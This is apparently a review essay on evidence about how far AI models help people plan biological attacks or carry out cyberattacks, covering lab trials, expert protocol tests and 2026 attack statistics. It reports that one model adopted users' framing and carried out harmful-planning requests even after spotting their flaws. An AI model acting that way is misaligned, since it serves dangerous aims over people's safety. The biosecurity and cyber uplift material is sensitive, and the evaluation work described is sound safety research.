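The first well-known trials found little benefit from language models. *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks*, from the US research institute RAND, describes one that the institute published in 2024. Several dozen researchers with backgrounds in biology, computing or operations worked in small teams for seven weeks to plan an imaginary attack. Some teams had language models and others had only the internet. Most of the plans had major flaws, and the experts who graded them gave the two sets of teams similar scores. The best plan came from a team of specialists in language models, but its chat logs showed that the ideas had come from academic papers, not the model.

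The organisers also reported that no model had produced meaningful information that the internet-only teams couldn't have found. That matches step 4 of the four-step argument, but the scores are much better evidence, because a model can help a team even with public information, though in this trial it apparently didn't. The models of the time were weak and sometimes refused to answer.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer more accurately. On a ten-point scale, accuracy averaged 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant.

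The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus examined the published figures and objected to how OpenAI had reached that conclusion. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten independent comparisons under that rule carry a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so statisticians often demand stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. OpenAI had done this, and Marcus pointed out that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have counted as significant without the correction.

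The correction is standard practice. It reduces false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test. OpenAI's result was therefore weak evidence of a small benefit rather than evidence of none. It also suggested that experts might gain more than students, which would make trials of beginners a poor guide to the total risk.

By 2025, written plans showed a clearer difference. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use a version of Claude without safeguards, while others had only the internet. Those who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, received much higher scores and made far fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had only eight to ten people and that the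 consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute looked at seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Until 2026, published trials of practical laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer. In the largest so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

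The participants attempted five tasks that simulated the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions or training on the equipment. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
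| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result was that five people in the internet group succeeded and four in the model group. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a benefit. If models had raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

The model group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell culture task, which meant keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one analysis and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times,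 which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely for the models and users in this trial, but a moderate one is quite possible.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people in the model group lost some confidence in the models, while the group without access became more convinced that models would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying that the models tended to give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

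Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory work depends on skill that no text can supply. Olvera compares biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly beside somebody who already knows how. Students may need more than 50 attempts to measure out a liquid properly. If lack of this skill is the main obstacle, a better model would change little.

But a reanalysis of the trial found that many people also went wrong at the first step of one core task, picking the right DNA fragments from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the practical work looked like the hard part. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and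 RAND read the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt.

The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 out of 56). The higher figure could be an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work. Still, the models had often given wrong advice about the choice, and newer models can correct such failures of information and reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, though nobody has yet published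 one on the same scale.

The cell culture result also weakens the strongest claims that laboratory skill is a barrier. Specialists had expected the task to be hard for anyone without a mentor, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet completed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The low completion rate for the full set of tasks supports Olvera's view, at least for beginners with eight weeks and nobody to teach them. The trial did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder for both groups.

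### The same novices' problem on a screen

Models help beginners far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight kinds of problem related to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets of problems, without models and with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The beginners with models beat the experts on three of those four sets.

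The sample was small here too. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without, and 47 people with technical training did the programming ones. A few participants found some of the test questions online. But these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large difference.

The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On one virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22 per cent, beginners with models 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The beginners didn't know when to trust an answer or what to ask next, so a model's test score can overstate how much it will help a beginner. A more skilful user could also get more from a model than beginners do in a trial.

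*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares such results with the laboratory findings and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that experts could use models to work in neighbouring fields, an effect that trials of complete beginners can't measure.

### Biologists and chemists with newer models

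The published laboratory trials have tested only novices. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial with 153 novices explains that experts are harder to study because they are difficult to recruit and researchers have no established procedure for scoring original work. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model can be trusted.

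The limited evidence on experts comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and it concerns written work. In a trial reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task with a published solution. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail.

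The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two critical mistakes.

In such a trial, plans can steadily improve while the number that work stays at zero. Suppose each of the 18 possible mistakes is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 6.6 mistakes, about one protocol in 3,700 would contain none. With 4.3, it would be about one in 140, and with 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, one in seven. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that counting only complete successes will give little warning before the first ones appear.

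In June, Anthropic described a different exercise, in which teams used Claude Mythos 5 for a beneficial task. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such an expert beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

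When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Reversals like this are unsurprising with only five or six teams. Neither exercise had a group working without a model, so the figure of 72.5 days is only an opinion, as is the graders' estimate for Mythos 5.2.

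Both exercises nevertheless suggest that a model can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist. It seems to do so without many new ideas. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced approaches that reviewers thought were new. In September, participants found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Published knowledge that these teams didn't already have apparently saved them weeks of work.

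The plans for causing harm were less successful. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan imaginary catastrophic attacks, and graders found critical gaps in all five plans. Mythos 5 tended to adopt the user's framing and sometimes carried out requests even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic's experts had observed in April that Mythos Preview seemed to help most where the user knew least. One of them attributed this impression to people's difficulty in noticing mistakes outside their own field.

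### Flaws that nobody had reported

A model can do many computer security tasks from start to finish, so researchers often test it without human participants. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released to the public in April 2026, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute estimates the attack would take an expert 20 hours. A simulation may be easier than a real network with people defending it, but the result doesn't depend on a beginner's skill at questioning a chatbot.

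It is also easier to establish that a finding is new here than in biology. If nobody has reported a flaw in a program, the training data almost certainly contains no description of it. It could contain one only if somebody had written about the flaw without telling the people responsible for the program. The flaw follows from the program's code, which the model can read while it works, so finding it is like factoring a large number. The flaw may well be of a familiar kind, just as many AI proofs used familiar methods.

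This is why Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software. thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers ways into "essentially all the software on Earth". Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and was more cautious. It found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, or turning them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

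People found far more software flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year, whatever Mythos Preview contributed. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. These flaws were already in the software, so finding more of them doesn't mean that programs became less safe, and reporting a flaw gives the software's owners a chance to fix it.

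Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. At that rate, they would exploit 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. The number of exploited flaws can therefore double even if attackers get no better at choosing among them.

Repairs haven't kept up with the flaws AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of such flaws. The list marked 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers. A model can search code continuously, but someone still has to confirm each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

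In October, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) describes the hurried repair. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The models had helped to produce new and dangerous information, and in this case defenders had it before attackers did.

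### Attacks that were faster and cheaper

Most of the AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 apparently needed no such discoveries. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's assessment that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

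Making attacks cheaper can increase harm without any new information. Suppose that one attempted break-in out of every 200 succeeds and brings the attacker $10,000, so the average attempt earns $50. If each attempt costs $100 in labour, the attacker loses money and has no reason to try. If a model cuts the cost to $10 without changing the method or its success rate, the average attempt makes a profit of $40, and the attacker can repeat it against every target with similar defences.

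Speed has a similar effect. An organisation that takes ten days to install a patch is fairly safe from attackers who need two weeks to exploit a published flaw, but not from attackers who need two days. In both examples, the model increased the damage even though the attacker could have learned everything from public sources, as stated in step 4.

Figures from Japan suggest that attacks can increase quickly. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least roughly eightfold.

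The British and Japanese evidence is observational, with no comparison group of attackers without models, so nobody can say how many of these break-ins would have happened anyway. Many of the Japanese cases are thought to involve AI, but probably not all. An attack can also involve AI without a model having helped the attacker. When hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, one step was to hijack an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told the Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI.

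### Why software came first

In computer security, the evidence includes attacks on real organisations, while in biology it still consists of plans, tests and harmless laboratory tasks. Much of the difference comes from how long it takes to find out whether something works. An agent that writes an attack program can run it against a copy of the target, read the error message and try again within seconds, so wrong advice delays it very little. In the laboratory trial, a wrong choice of fragment could waste days of work before the participant noticed a problem.

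Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. On average, a machine that takes ten seconds per attempt will succeed in less than three hours, while a person who takes a week per attempt will need about 19 years. A model that raises the chance to one in 100 reduces these waits to about 17 minutes and two years. Both waits become ten times shorter, but only the machine can make up for a poor model by making more attempts.

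Cyberattacks also require few materials. Attackers can rent computing power, copy a working program for free and run it in many places at once. Biological work requires equipment and supplies, and people have to repeat it by hand each time.

Automated laboratories may narrow this gap. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into DNA experiments and run the instruments. Using such a laboratory takes much less practical skill. But people built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals, and its makers did not test whether a novice could use it to do anything dangerous.
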